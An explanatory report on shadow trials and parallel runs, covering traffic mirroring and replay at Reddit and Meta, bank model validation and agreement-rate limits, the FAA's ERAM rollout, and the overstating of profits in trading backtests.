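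When Reddit was moving its comments system from the programming language Python to Go, it gave the new code separate databases where it could save data freely. InfoQ's *Reddit Migrates Comment Backend from Python to Go Microservice to Halve Latency* (2025) reports that testing just three kinds of write took 18 checks. Some mismatches appeared only because the old system had saved something between the new system's write and the comparison.

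Separate databases can also come to hold different data if changes reach them in a different order. *Tap compare testing for service migration* suggests refreshing the copy regularly and recording each item's version number before and after a write, so that engineers can recognize mismatches caused by old data.

New code that sends emails or charges cards needs fake versions of the outside services. A fake payment service that approves every card lets the code run to the end but doesn't test how it handles a declined card. Blocking the call may test even less. By default, ServiceLab drops database writes and most calls to other services from one of Meta's largest platforms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some code therefore never runs, so ServiceLab can miss slowdowns in it.

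Google's *Client-Transparent Migrations* points out that two systems may give identical replies but leave different data behind, including billing records that the customer sees only when the invoice arrives. At Reddit, the old Python services at first could not read some of the data that the new code had saved, but the engineers found and fixed this during the migration. Once the new code took over, the time within which 99% of the most important writes finished fell by half.

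### When test traffic crashes real services

A copy can still do harm when its writes are blocked. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the system that chooses which posts and videos Meta's users see. The test platform records at most about one in 14,800 live requests and replays them, typically within one to four hours, to two copies of a service, one with a proposed change and one without. The inputs are stored, as in a backtest, but they are only hours old.

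Each request passes through a chain of services, such as a ranking service that puts possible posts in order and a prediction service that runs machine-learning models on scarce, specialized chips. Duplicating the whole chain for every test would be too expensive, so the copied requests call some of the services that real requests use. Even a few of these calls can do harm, because a single bad request can disable a machine. Wang and colleagues had dismissed the extra load from such calls on another Meta platform as negligible beside the traffic from billions of users, but the amount of load doesn't measure this risk.

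In one incident, replayed requests exposed a fault in a shared ranking service. When a request took too long, the service canceled it and released its memory. If a background task was still using that memory, the worker (one running instance of the service) crashed. Ordinary traffic had rarely triggered the fault, but the replayed requests triggered it repeatedly, so workers kept crashing and restarting. Automated checks detected the crashes quickly, but the cause was harder to find because the crash reports identified the ranking service and not the experiment sending the requests.

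The replayed requests came from ordinary traffic, and their content did not cause the crash. The worker crashed only if the time limit expired while the background task was running. Nadgowda and colleagues explain that replay changes timing because it repeats requests and keeps the tested service busy, which affects queues, caches and the speed of other services. A request that finished normally the first time can therefore fail in replay. Suppose the limit is 500 milliseconds and a request needs 300 milliseconds of work. If it waits 50 milliseconds in the live system, it finishes at 350, but if it waits 250 milliseconds in replay, it is still running when the limit expires, and the worker may crash. The bug is real, but the crash rate in replay is a poor estimate of the rate in normal use.

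In the other incident, the proposed change itself was faulty. The ranking service was supposed to send the prediction service a table with one row for each possible post, but for one model the new code sent only one row. This caused an error on the chips, and the affected workers could not serve any requests until they restarted. The same fault later reached the prediction service through other routes.

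Even a small test can do a lot of damage. Suppose 1,000 workers handle a million requests, and an experiment sends 1,000 of those requests, or 0.1%. If the experiment's requests are malformed and each reaches a different worker, they can disable every worker.

Meta now uses three safeguards. The strongest is an isolated tier, a separate group of workers that handles only test traffic. For ranking, these tiers process billions of replayed requests a day with less than 1% of the capacity of the corresponding live service. Over 90 days they had more than 200,000 abnormal worker exits, none of which directly affected workers serving users. Many were repeats of the same crash, so there were far fewer separate bugs.

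Where a service is too expensive to duplicate, monitors check its health during each experiment and cancel the experiment if a problem persists. Over three months, they canceled about 5% of the experiments on the ranking service studied. About four-fifths of these cancellations happened because prediction workers were crashing, whatever the cause, and one disturbance could stop several experiments, so a canceled experiment did not necessarily contain a faulty change. The rest, about 1% of all experiments, followed malformed requests that the monitor had traced to the experiment itself. Half of the cancellations for poor health came within about a minute of the first sign of trouble, which is too late if one request can disable a worker.

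The third safeguard, traffic pinning, limits the damage an experiment can do before a monitor reacts. It sends the experiment's requests to one group of prediction workers instead of spreading them over all the groups that serve a model. A bad request can crash only workers in that group, though the concentrated traffic may slow those workers down.

Faults continued during the 81 days after all three safeguards were in place, but Meta's measure of the resources lost to them stayed at zero. Nadgowda and colleagues do not claim that the safeguards reduced the number of faults.

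Test traffic can also affect live systems without crashing anything. Replayed requests for an outdated model made it look as if the model was still in use, which delayed its removal. Replayed requests can also distort the traffic figures engineers use to decide how many servers they need.

### What changes when users get the new replies

Mirroring predicts crashes, response times and differences in output well, because these depend mostly on the code and the requests. Response times are the least certain of the three. Meta's replay can show that a change makes a service slower, but the size of the slowdown may vary with load.

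As with recommender systems, mirroring cannot show how users will respond to output they never see. The next copied request also depends on what the old version displayed. This is a particular problem for chatbots, because each user message may depend on the previous answer.

A mirrored test can also underestimate how quickly an overload will grow. When a mirrored request fails, the proxy discards the error, so the browser has no reason to retry. On a live site, many browsers would retry and add to the load, as they did when Facebook's load balancers ran out of connections.

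GitHub's *How we improved availability through iterative simplification* describes using Scientist to compare changes with the old code, then releasing them to early-access users and a growing share of everyone else, with the option of reverting.

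## Bank risk models: agreeing with the old model and being right

GitHub's new merge code matched the old code for 24 hours, which was good evidence that the new code worked because both versions were meant to produce the same results. A bank, however, usually replaces a risk model to get better estimates, so it gains nothing if the new model matches the old one exactly.

Bank supervisors distinguish benchmarking, which compares a model's estimates with those of another model, from outcomes analysis, which compares them with what later happened. People often confuse the two. A shadow trial can provide data for both, but the bank can finish the benchmarking in a day and may have to wait a year or more for the outcomes. That delay makes it tempting to treat agreement between the models as proof that the new one is accurate.

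### Benchmarking and outcomes analysis

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), also a bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017 with small technical changes as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

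The guidance suggests benchmarking a bank's credit model against a vendor's model or data from credit bureaus. It also suggests checking a fast model for pricing securities against a more accurate one that takes too long to run every day. A match with the slower model is strong evidence that the fast one is accurate, much stronger than a match with a model the bank is replacing because it performs badly.

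The FDIC says that a difference between a model and its benchmark does not prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction. A close match is evidence for the model, but it can also give the bank a "false degree of comfort". Suppose a bank and its vendor both built their models on loans from years when house prices were rising. The two models may agree closely and both underestimate losses when prices fall.

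The guidance describes a test called parallel outcomes analysis. When a bank adjusts a model, it compares the forecasts of the original and adjusted models with what happened. If the adjusted model does not do better, it probably needs more changes, or even a complete redesign, before it replaces the original.

In an invented example, a bank has 10,000 business loans. The original model predicts that 200 of the borrowers will default within a year, and the adjusted model predicts 300. Benchmarking shows only that the forecasts differ by 100 defaults. A year later, 280 borrowers have defaulted, so the adjusted model was off by 20 and the original by 80.

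The bank can score both models against actual repayments because it has already made the loans, and a forecast that is only logged does not affect whether borrowers repay. It cannot score forecasts for applicants it turned down, because there are no repayments to check.

Even so, one year is weak evidence, because a recession pushes many borrowers into default together. The original model might be the better one in most years and have missed by 80 because this year was a bad one. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, chance would typically move the total by only about 17, and a miss of 80 would be strong evidence against the model. A model could also get the total right and still be useless for deciding whom to watch, if it predicted 280 defaults but gave its highest risk scores to the safest borrowers. The guidance therefore calls for several tests, some to check whether a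 model ranks cases correctly and others to check whether its forecasts are the right size.

Supervisors use "back-testing" to mean comparing a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that its developers did not use to build it. The best-known example is its use on value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a bank's trading portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the bank would expect two or three larger losses. Suppose its old and new models both put the figure at $10 million every day, and losses exceed $10 million on 12 days. The models agree perfectly, but both estimates are too low. The FDIC also wants banks to check whether such days cluster, because 12 in one month may mean the model reacts too slowly to a change in the market.

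When a forecast takes years to test, the guidance recommends adding early-warning measures that start soon after launch. For ten-year loans, an obvious one is the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first few months. Such measures can expose a bad model quickly, but the guidance still calls for the longer test.

### What an agreement rate says about accuracy

A project team often knows only how accurate the old model was in an earlier study and how often the new model agrees with it. For yes/no decisions, such as whether to expect a borrower to default, we can work out exactly how much the team can infer about the new model's accuracy from these two numbers.

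Let a be the share of cases in which the incumbent is right, g the share in which the candidate agrees with it, and c the candidate's unknown accuracy. All three must refer to the same kind of cases. When the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let w be the share of disputed cases in which the candidate is the one that is right. Compared with the incumbent, the candidate gains those cases and loses the other disputed ones, so:

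c = a + (1 − g) × (2w − 1)

The team doesn't know w, but w cannot be below 0 or above 1. The candidate also cannot win more disputes than the incumbent made errors, or lose more than the incumbent got right. Together these limits give:

|a + g − 1| ≤ c ≤ 1 − |a − g|

If the incumbent is 90% accurate and the candidate agrees with it 90% of the time, the candidate's accuracy is between 80% and 100%. In 1,000 cases, the incumbent makes 100 errors and the models disagree 100 times. If the disagreements fall exactly on the incumbent's errors, the candidate makes no errors. If the incumbent is right every time they disagree, the candidate makes 200 errors, 100 of its own and the same 100 as the incumbent.

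The table shows the range for an incumbent that is right 90% of the time.

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible accuracy of candidate | Highest possible accuracy of candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 85% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 98% | 88% | 92% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

A perfect new model would agree with this incumbent in exactly 90% of cases. If the bank requires 98% agreement before launch, it will reject that model but might accept one that is right only 88% of the time.

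Raising the agreement target from 90% to 98% lifts the worst possible accuracy from 80% to 88%, but it lowers the best possible accuracy by the same eight points. A bank that is content with its current model may accept this because it cares more about avoiding a disaster than about finding an improvement. A bank should not want that trade if it is replacing a model that makes too many errors.

The solution is to check the disputed cases. Suppose reviewers can establish the right answer in the 100 disputes and find that the candidate was right in 70. Its accuracy is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 94%. The insurer could not settle its disputed claims this way, but the bank can, because the borrower either defaults or does not, whichever model made the forecast.

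With three or more possible answers, both models can be wrong when they disagree. The upper limit stays the same, but the lower one becomes a + g − 1, or zero if that is negative. When models estimate amounts, similar limits apply to the size of the new model's error. If the old model's forecast of losses was off by $2 million and the new model's forecast differs from it by $1 million, the new one was off by between $1 million and $3 million.

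The agreement rate between two models is especially uninformative when the event they predict is rare. Suppose each model flags 200 of 10,000 borrowers as likely to default, and no borrower is on both lists. The models still agree on 9,600 borrowers, or 96%, because both classify nearly everyone as likely to repay. A team testing such models should also report how much the two lists overlap.

### Where agreement is useful

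If a bank moves an unchanged model to new software, the two versions should give the same estimates, so checking that they agree is as fair a test as it is in payroll.

Even when the models are supposed to differ, the agreement rate can reveal faults long before outcomes are known. If the rate usually stays near 92% and falls to 70% overnight, the most likely cause is a fault in the data, such as a field that has switched from dollars to thousands of dollars. The limits above also mean that two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree in at least 80% of cases, so if they agree in only 70%, at least one of them is less accurate than the bank believes.

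The FDIC expects banks to investigate what caused a discrepancy and whether its size is reasonable for that comparison. So setting an expected range for agreement makes more sense than setting a minimum. An agreement rate above the range also needs explaining, because the candidate may have copied the old model's errors.

Bank staff sometimes override a model, for example by approving a loan that it scored as too risky. Under the guidance, banks should track these overrides. If they are frequent or consistently improve results, the model probably needs revision. In a shadow trial, overrides can also help to interpret disagreements between the candidate and the old model. If these occur mostly in cases that experienced staff also override, and the candidate matches the staff's decisions, they count in its favor even though they lower its agreement with the old model.

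Reviews of cases where the two models disagree can be biased. The guidance warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on new loans may question every case in which the candidate model estimates more risk than the old one, and none in which it estimates less. Reviewers would do better to check both kinds of cases without knowing which model produced which estimate.

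### The parallel run in the capital rules

US supervisors made a parallel run compulsory for the models that the largest banks use to work out how much capital they must hold. Capital is money from shareholders and certain other investors that can absorb losses. The riskier a bank's loans and other assets, the more capital it needs. Under the standardized approach, regulations set a risk weight for each type of asset. Under the "advanced approaches", which apply to the largest internationally active banks, each bank estimates much of the risk with its own models.

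Three of the main estimates for a loan are the probability that the borrower will default, the share of the money the bank would then lose, and the amount the borrower would owe at the time. Multiplying them gives the expected loss. A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss on default has an expected loss of $8,000. If the model underestimates the chance of default at 1%, the calculated loss is only $4,000. The capital formula is more complicated because capital has to cover losses beyond the expected ones, but an optimistic estimate generally lowers the requirement. The bank therefore benefits from an overly optimistic model, so a supervisor has good reason to want a trial first.

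According to the Federal Reserve's *Advanced Approaches Capital Framework Implementation*, a bank adopts a written plan, then runs the new calculations for at least four consecutive calendar quarters while meeting all the qualification requirements. Before the new calculations count, the bank's supervisor must conclude that the bank complies fully, that the parallel run was satisfactory, and that the bank has adequate processes for staying compliant.

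None of this requires the new capital figure to match the old one, and the advanced approaches would have had little purpose if it did. Four quarters can show whether a bank is able to collect the data, control its systems and produce the figures on time. But the run is not a full outcomes analysis, because it cannot test whether the bank's estimates would hold up in a severe recession unless one happens to occur. The rule requires banks to demonstrate that their estimates reflect long-run experience, including downturns, and that evidence has to come mainly from historical data.

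The agencies adopted the advanced approaches in 2007 but did not approve the first banks until 21 February 2014. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014), eight groups had completed their parallel runs: Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Northern Trust, State Street and U.S. Bancorp. They began using the new calculations in the second quarter of 2014. The agencies granted more approvals in March 2015.

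The parallel runs also exposed problems in the regulations. The agencies published corrections in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, based largely on what they had observed while reviewing the runs. The corrections specified how often banks must review their rating systems, how independent the development of those systems must be, and what periods their data on defaults and losses must cover. They also clarified that banks must account for changes in their lending practices and use all relevant data when rating borrowers.

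Other corrections fixed cross-references that pointed to the wrong section. One provision told banks how to treat collateral they had posted, but referred them only to the rules for ordinary loans, even though the collateral could also be shares or securitized debt. A bank programming the calculation from the text would have had to guess how to treat those. The agencies maintained that they were clarifying the requirements for rating systems, not changing them, and that banks that had finished their parallel runs had already shown they met the requirements. Still, running a trial at several banks at once is a good way to find ambiguous rules, because each bank has to turn the same text into working software.

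A bank that passed still had to calculate its capital ratio (capital divided by risk-weighted assets) under both the standardized and advanced approaches and use the lower result. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, and the standardized approach gives it $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, for a ratio of 10%. If its own models give $80 billion, the ratio under the advanced approaches is 12.5%, and the bank must still use 10%. If they give $125 billion, the ratio is 8%, and the bank must use that.

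In effect, the candidate model could raise the capital requirement but not lower it. This limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, but doesn't eliminate it. If the bank's risk-weighted assets should be $125 billion and its models give $110 billion, it will report a capital ratio of 9.1% instead of 8%.

The parallel run may soon lose its purpose. On 19 March 2026, the agencies proposed to remove the advanced approaches and have the largest banks calculate their capital ratios under a single new framework (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) describes the replacement as a set of standardized methods for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. Banks could still use their own models for market risk in trading. On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that she expected to finalize the proposal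 shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

### New guidance and the gap for AI

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. It keeps outcomes analysis as part of validation but no longer mentions parallel outcomes analysis. It mentions benchmarking only as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound, and it does not repeat the warning about false comfort.

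The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The new text leaves more to each bank's judgment, which suits a bank whose models carry little risk. But a validation team that wants to delay a launch until it has a year of outcomes can no longer cite a passage that describes the test it wants to run.

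The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and changing quickly. It still covers other machine-learning models, but it excludes software that only follows fixed rules, unless the software's design rests on statistical, economic or financial theory. So if a bank runs an AI agent in shadow beside an old set of fixed rules for blocking payments, the guidance may cover neither system. Banks should still choose suitable controls for such tools under their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out the concerns about AI themselves.

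The UK does not make this exception. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to any model that informs business decisions, regardless of technology. Its five principles include independent validation. The PRA also expects banks to manage the risks of AI in their models and to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. But SS1/23 covers only firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so some UK banks are outside it.

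The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which accompanied the April guidance, announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

The OCC published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026 that sets no requirements for banks. It uses "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, and deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. The OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure and how much it can do without a person, rather than by its sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal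 documents.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework treats some principles of model risk management as potentially useful for these systems. It lets banks adapt those principles when a system can answer the same question differently each time or an outside supplier keeps updating it. A bank can handle variable answers by running each case several times and measuring the noise, as Twitter did with Diffy. Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle to outcomes analysis. If loans take a year to show whether a forecast was right and the supplier replaces the model every four months, the version the bank finally scores will be three updates out of date.

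## Air traffic control: running old and new systems side by side

Air traffic controllers, like banks, keep an old system for a long time after its replacement arrives, but they do so for safety. A bank can wait a year to find out whether its new risk model was right, because the old model keeps working and nobody is in danger. Planes are in the air day and night, and a fault can contribute to a collision, so a control center can't switch everything in one weekend, as TSB did, and then spend months on repairs.

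In the main American case, controllers switched between a 1970s computer system and its replacement for years. They used the new system to guide real traffic whenever it was on, so much of this was not a shadow trial. The old system was mainly a backup, and controllers needed it several times.

### Passive and active shadow mode

Europe's standard method for testing new ideas in air traffic control is the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, developed it with research partners in 2004, according to *What is E-OCVM* (2007). SESAR, the European Union's program for modernizing air traffic management, uses it to plan trials.

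*Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, a SESAR plan, deals with remote towers, where controllers watch an airport on screens instead of through a window. Its trials use passive shadow mode, in which the new system runs without interfering or taking an active part in traffic control. In active shadow mode the new system does take part, typically with controllers using it for some of the real work while the existing system stays on and colleagues stand ready to take over. Only the passive kind is strictly a shadow trial, and the active kind is closer to a supervised canary release.

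Passive trials come between simulation and live trials. In a simulator, controllers use the new system to direct simulated aircraft. In a passive trial, the aircraft are real, but they respond to controllers using the old system. Suppose two planes are converging at 35,000 feet. The controller in charge turns one left, while a colleague at the shadow position would have told the other to climb. Within a minute, the turn has resolved the conflict on both screens, so nobody will know whether the climb would have taken the second plane too close to a third.

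Passive trials are much better at checking facts, such as whether the new screen shows the right flight number beside each plane, because engineers can compare the old and new screens. They are poor at testing handoffs, in which one controller passes a plane to the next. A real handoff would require the new system to exchange messages with neighboring computers, and a passive system may not send any.

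### ERAM passes its tests, then meets real traffic

In 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired Lockheed Martin to build En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), which would replace the Host system at the 20 centers that control high-altitude traffic over the continental United States. ERAM combines radar data with flight plans, shows controllers where each plane is, and warns of possible conflicts, but controllers decide what to tell the pilots. Much of its history comes from audits by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, above all *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012).

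The FAA budgeted $2.1 billion for ERAM and planned to have it in use everywhere by the end of 2010. Its 2009 notice to managers, *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*, allowed about 18 months for the whole transition.

ERAM passed its acceptance tests at an FAA laboratory in New Jersey in 2007. The tests did not fully cover its links to radars and other computer systems, or traffic that crosses several sectors (the blocks of airspace into which each center divides its work). Avionics Magazine (2012) reported that people blamed the later problems on testing with simulated aircraft instead of real ones. After accepting the system, the FAA had to pay to fix any problems found later.

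Controllers in Salt Lake City began using ERAM on real traffic on 17 June 2009 (Reason Foundation, *Air Traffic Control Reform Newsletter #64*), starting with selected sectors on late-night shifts (Aviation Week, *ERAM Goes Live*). In October the controllers' union said that a test had gone well in light traffic but failed when traffic increased (Spence, 2009, *NextGen computer doesn’t keep up*). An FAA spokeswoman replied that this was the normal way to find bugs (AVweb, *NATCA, FAA Spar Over NextGen Implementation Snags*).

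Six months later the inspector general, Calvin Scovel, listed the main faults in his testimony to Congress, *Challenges in Meeting FAA's Long-Term Goals* (Scovel, 2010): radar processors failed, handoffs went wrong, and ERAM attached flight information to the wrong planes. In one case, when two planes at different altitudes crossed on the screen, ERAM displayed a third that did not exist and gave a false conflict alert.

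The FAA could probably have found some of these faults without putting ERAM in charge of any aircraft. A passive trial with live radar data would probably have revealed phantom planes and wrong labels, because ERAM's screens would have differed from Host's. Handoffs were harder to test this way, and so was the effect of heavy traffic, because part of the system's load comes from what controllers type. But the FAA did not require thorough testing with live traffic at a working center before it accepted ERAM.

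The FAA introduced ERAM in timed runs that grew longer. A center began with runs of four to eight hours at quiet times during the week, moved on to 48-hour runs at weekends, and then tried weekdays and longer periods. Between runs, controllers went back to Host. This approach limits the harm from a fault but, like TSB's small early services, reveals little about how the system performs under heavy use.

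The FAA nevertheless used a milestone called "initial operating capability" to decide when to move on to more centers, although the milestone meant only that ERAM was ready for very limited use. The Houston center reached it in April 2012, when software problems still prevented controllers there from using ERAM in the daytime or at peak periods.

### Going back to Host

The table lists the main setbacks at the first two centers. The entry for March 2010 comes from Nextgov's *FAA defends big budget hike for new air traffic control system* (2010).

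| Date | Center | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Salt Lake City | Live test failed and the FAA took ERAM offline |
| By March 2010 | Salt Lake City | ERAM offline for repairs to software and interfaces |
| October to December 2010 | Salt Lake City and Seattle | Critical failures at both, and Seattle returned to the old system |
| November 2011 | Salt Lake City | Critical failure, then several hours on the old backup system |
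| March and April 2012 | Seattle | Two more critical failures |

Switching back did not always go smoothly. The union told AVweb that when ERAM failed in October 2009, the backup also caused serious problems. Information about planes disappeared from controllers' screens, some flights were late, and the trouble affected all five neighboring centers. A fallback must have current information about every flight when it takes over, so it needs as much testing as the new system.

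In early 2011 the FAA's own assessment team found 17 hazards and concluded that ERAM was not ready for national use. The FAA declared it ready for more centers anyway, but canceled the next launches after working groups of its own staff and the union called for a halt. The two sides then agreed on 117 issues to deal with first.

Late that year, while testing an emergency repair, engineers found a critical fault that had been in the software for at least a year. ERAM had been in continuous use at Salt Lake City for about that long, and at Seattle for almost as long, without anyone noticing the fault. The DOT Office of Inspector General warned that it could have caused critical failures at new sites. Success at one center is limited evidence that the system will work at another, particularly in places like Chicago and Los Angeles, where sectors are smaller and more crowded.

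ERAM has two identical channels, so that one can take over if the other fails. But sometimes both failed at once, or one brought down the other, and each time the center briefly lost control of its traffic. Copies of the same software share the same faults. As a hypothetical example, if each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000 and the failures are independent, then across 20 centers, both channels at a center will fail in the same hour about once in 570 years. If one failure in ten instead comes from a fault that stops both channels, a double failure will happen nearly twice a year.

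During the transition, the FAA also had a backup that ran on different hardware and software, which it planned to remove once ERAM was fully working. Controllers, technicians and testers objected, and the FAA modified the backup so it could stay after Host was gone.

In early 2011, keeping Host running cost about $1.4 million a month, far less than the nearly $16 million a month the FAA was spending on ERAM's problems. Staffing Host was harder because its experienced technicians were retiring. The FAA had to keep training new ones for a system it was about to scrap, and it struggled to find instructors.

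By August 2013, 16 of the 20 centers were using ERAM at least part of the time, and 11 relied on it fully. Controllers working on the project still worried that the FAA was rushing, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Made Progress Fielding ERAM, but Critical Work on Complex Sites* (2013). The FAA announced completion on 30 April 2015, more than four years late. AIN's *FAA Declares New En Route Automation System Is Operational* (2015) reported a final cost of $2.48 billion.

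Nearly six years of gradual introduction did not remove every serious fault. Carey reports in *IG Urges FAA Action To Prevent ERAM Outages* that seven ERAM outages after 2014 drew the inspector general's attention, and that auditors still considered the system vulnerable after the FAA had dealt with the causes of those outages. Collisions are far rarer than outages, so even a transition this long was too short to measure how ERAM affected the risk of such a rare accident.

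The FAA planned to keep a fallback again when it replaced ERAM's processors. The *ERAM Article 13 Report* (2019) from PASS, a technicians' union, describes plans to start live use in two sectors of each area at centers such as Minneapolis, then extend it to the whole center about three months later. The old processors would keep running throughout, in case the display software failed on the new ones.

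### Two systems, two sets of rules

Controllers who alternate between systems have to learn different procedures as well as a new screen. FAA (2010) set out rules that applied only while a center was using ERAM, and the ordinary rules returned whenever it went back to Host. For example, when handing over a plane that radar could not identify by an individual code, controllers often had to confirm its position aloud, but not between two ERAM sectors. If a neighboring center was running only Host's backup radar processing, they had to make handoffs to it by telephone. The right procedure could therefore depend on the equipment at both ends, and either might change between shifts.

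The longer controllers use the new system, the less practice they get on the old one. That probably makes falling back to it less safe just as managers are becoming more confident about the replacement. Regular sessions on the old system would help, but they take working hours from controllers who are also learning the new one.

A shadow position avoids some of these difficulties but gives a misleading picture of the workload. The person in it has plenty of time to notice and record faults because they don't talk to pilots and aren't responsible for keeping planes apart. On live traffic, ERAM's wrong labels forced controllers to retype information for one or more planes, which distracted them and created new chances for error.

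Suppose a controller has to correct a label every five minutes, and each correction takes 20 seconds. Corrections would take up less than 7% of working time on average, but most would fall in the busiest minutes if labels detach from their planes mainly when planes are close together on the screen. A shadow trial can count the wrong labels, but testing whether controllers can cope with them requires real traffic or at least a demanding simulation.

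The FAA also failed to tell staff at the first centers that the early software was immature and that they would be expected to help find its faults. The staff had expected a system that looked and worked like Host. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that this damaged their confidence in ERAM and contributed to the unexpectedly high number of problem reports. A high number of reports may therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with the new system, so someone has to separate complaints about a changed layout from reports of a dangerous fault.

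France prepared its controllers and control rooms well before its own change of system. The state air navigation service, DSNA, developed the new system, 4-Flight, with the company Thales. The two pilot centers, Reims and Marseille, each had to fit in enough new workstations without reducing the traffic they could handle. Half of the control positions at Reims had the new equipment before the launch, according to CANSO's *DSNA and Thales on track to deliver 4-FLIGHT in winter 2021/2022*.

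DSNA (2019) planned live trials that would include centers bordering Marseille's airspace, in France and abroad. Such trials test the links between systems that the FAA's laboratory had not fully covered. DSNA also planned an initial training module for all 250 Marseille controllers in 2020. But Marseille did not switch until 6 December 2022 (DSNA and Thales, 2022), so controllers who took the module on schedule would have needed refresher training. The winter launch at Reims was also postponed, with a new planned date of 14 June 2022 (DSNA, 2022). These accounts come from the organizations running the project, so they are better evidence of how France prepared than of how well the switch went.

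### Replacing ERAM

The United States is preparing to replace ERAM as part of a new national air traffic control system, announced in May 2025. The FAA asked companies for proposals for a Common Automation Platform, which would replace both ERAM and STARS, the system for traffic near airports (FAA, 2025). The request closed in December 2025, and the FAA then gave no update for months, according to FLYING's *RTX Seeks Larger Role in FAA’s $12.5B ATC Overhaul*. An October 2026 article by Leidos, a supplier, *Air Traffic Management of the Future*, still described the platform as something the FAA was seeking.

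The FAA's *What We're Doing* gives the end of 2028 as the goal for the new national system. If that includes the common platform, the FAA has 25 months left to choose a design, test it, train controllers and convert the centers. After passing its acceptance tests, ERAM still took 70 months to go from first live use to completion. Funding is also uncertain, since the government was still asking Congress for another $20 billion in April 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

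The FAA also plans to extend ERAM to Honolulu and Anchorage starting in 2027, according to its *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*, so some controllers may be learning ERAM while others prepare to stop using it.

The FAA's contract with Peraton, which is coordinating the project, holds the company accountable for missed deadlines as well as poor performance. With ERAM, pressure to reach milestones early led managers to dismiss warning signs. FLYING's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* reported that the inspector general has urged the FAA to plan realistically and train its workforce better this time. Using a single platform also makes the fallback more demanding. To match the protection that Host gave during the last transition, the FAA would need to keep both ERAM and STARS ready to take back control, with technicians and practiced controllers for each.

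## Trading: from paper profits to live results

A passive trial in air traffic control cannot show how a plane would have responded to an instruction that nobody gave. Trading looks easier to test because market prices are public. If a new strategy would have bought a share for $50 in the morning and the price is $51 that evening, the strategy appears to have made $1, even though nobody bought the share.

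Traders can test a strategy without risking money by running a backtest on past prices or by paper trading. In paper trading, the strategy receives live prices and places imaginary orders, and a program records what those orders would have earned. Paper trading is therefore a shadow trial, though often without an incumbent.

Both methods tend to overstate profits. Researchers try many strategies and keep the ones with the best results, which are partly due to luck. Simulated orders usually get better prices than real ones. A profitable strategy also attracts competitors, whose trades reduce its profits.

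### The best of many worthless strategies

Traders often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, such as a government bill, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. It is usually expressed per year. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over a single year varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.

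Someone who tests many worthless strategies and keeps the best will therefore find one that looks good. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximate formula for how good the best of N will look after y years:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] ÷ √y

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For ten strategies and one year of data, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and 1.79, and their weighted average is 1.57. The table gives more results from the formula.

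| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 2.62 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

The formula assumes that the strategies are independent. Variants of one idea tend to win and lose together, so a thousand variants may amount to far fewer independent attempts. Even so, investors can't judge the winning strategy if the researcher doesn't report how many they tried.

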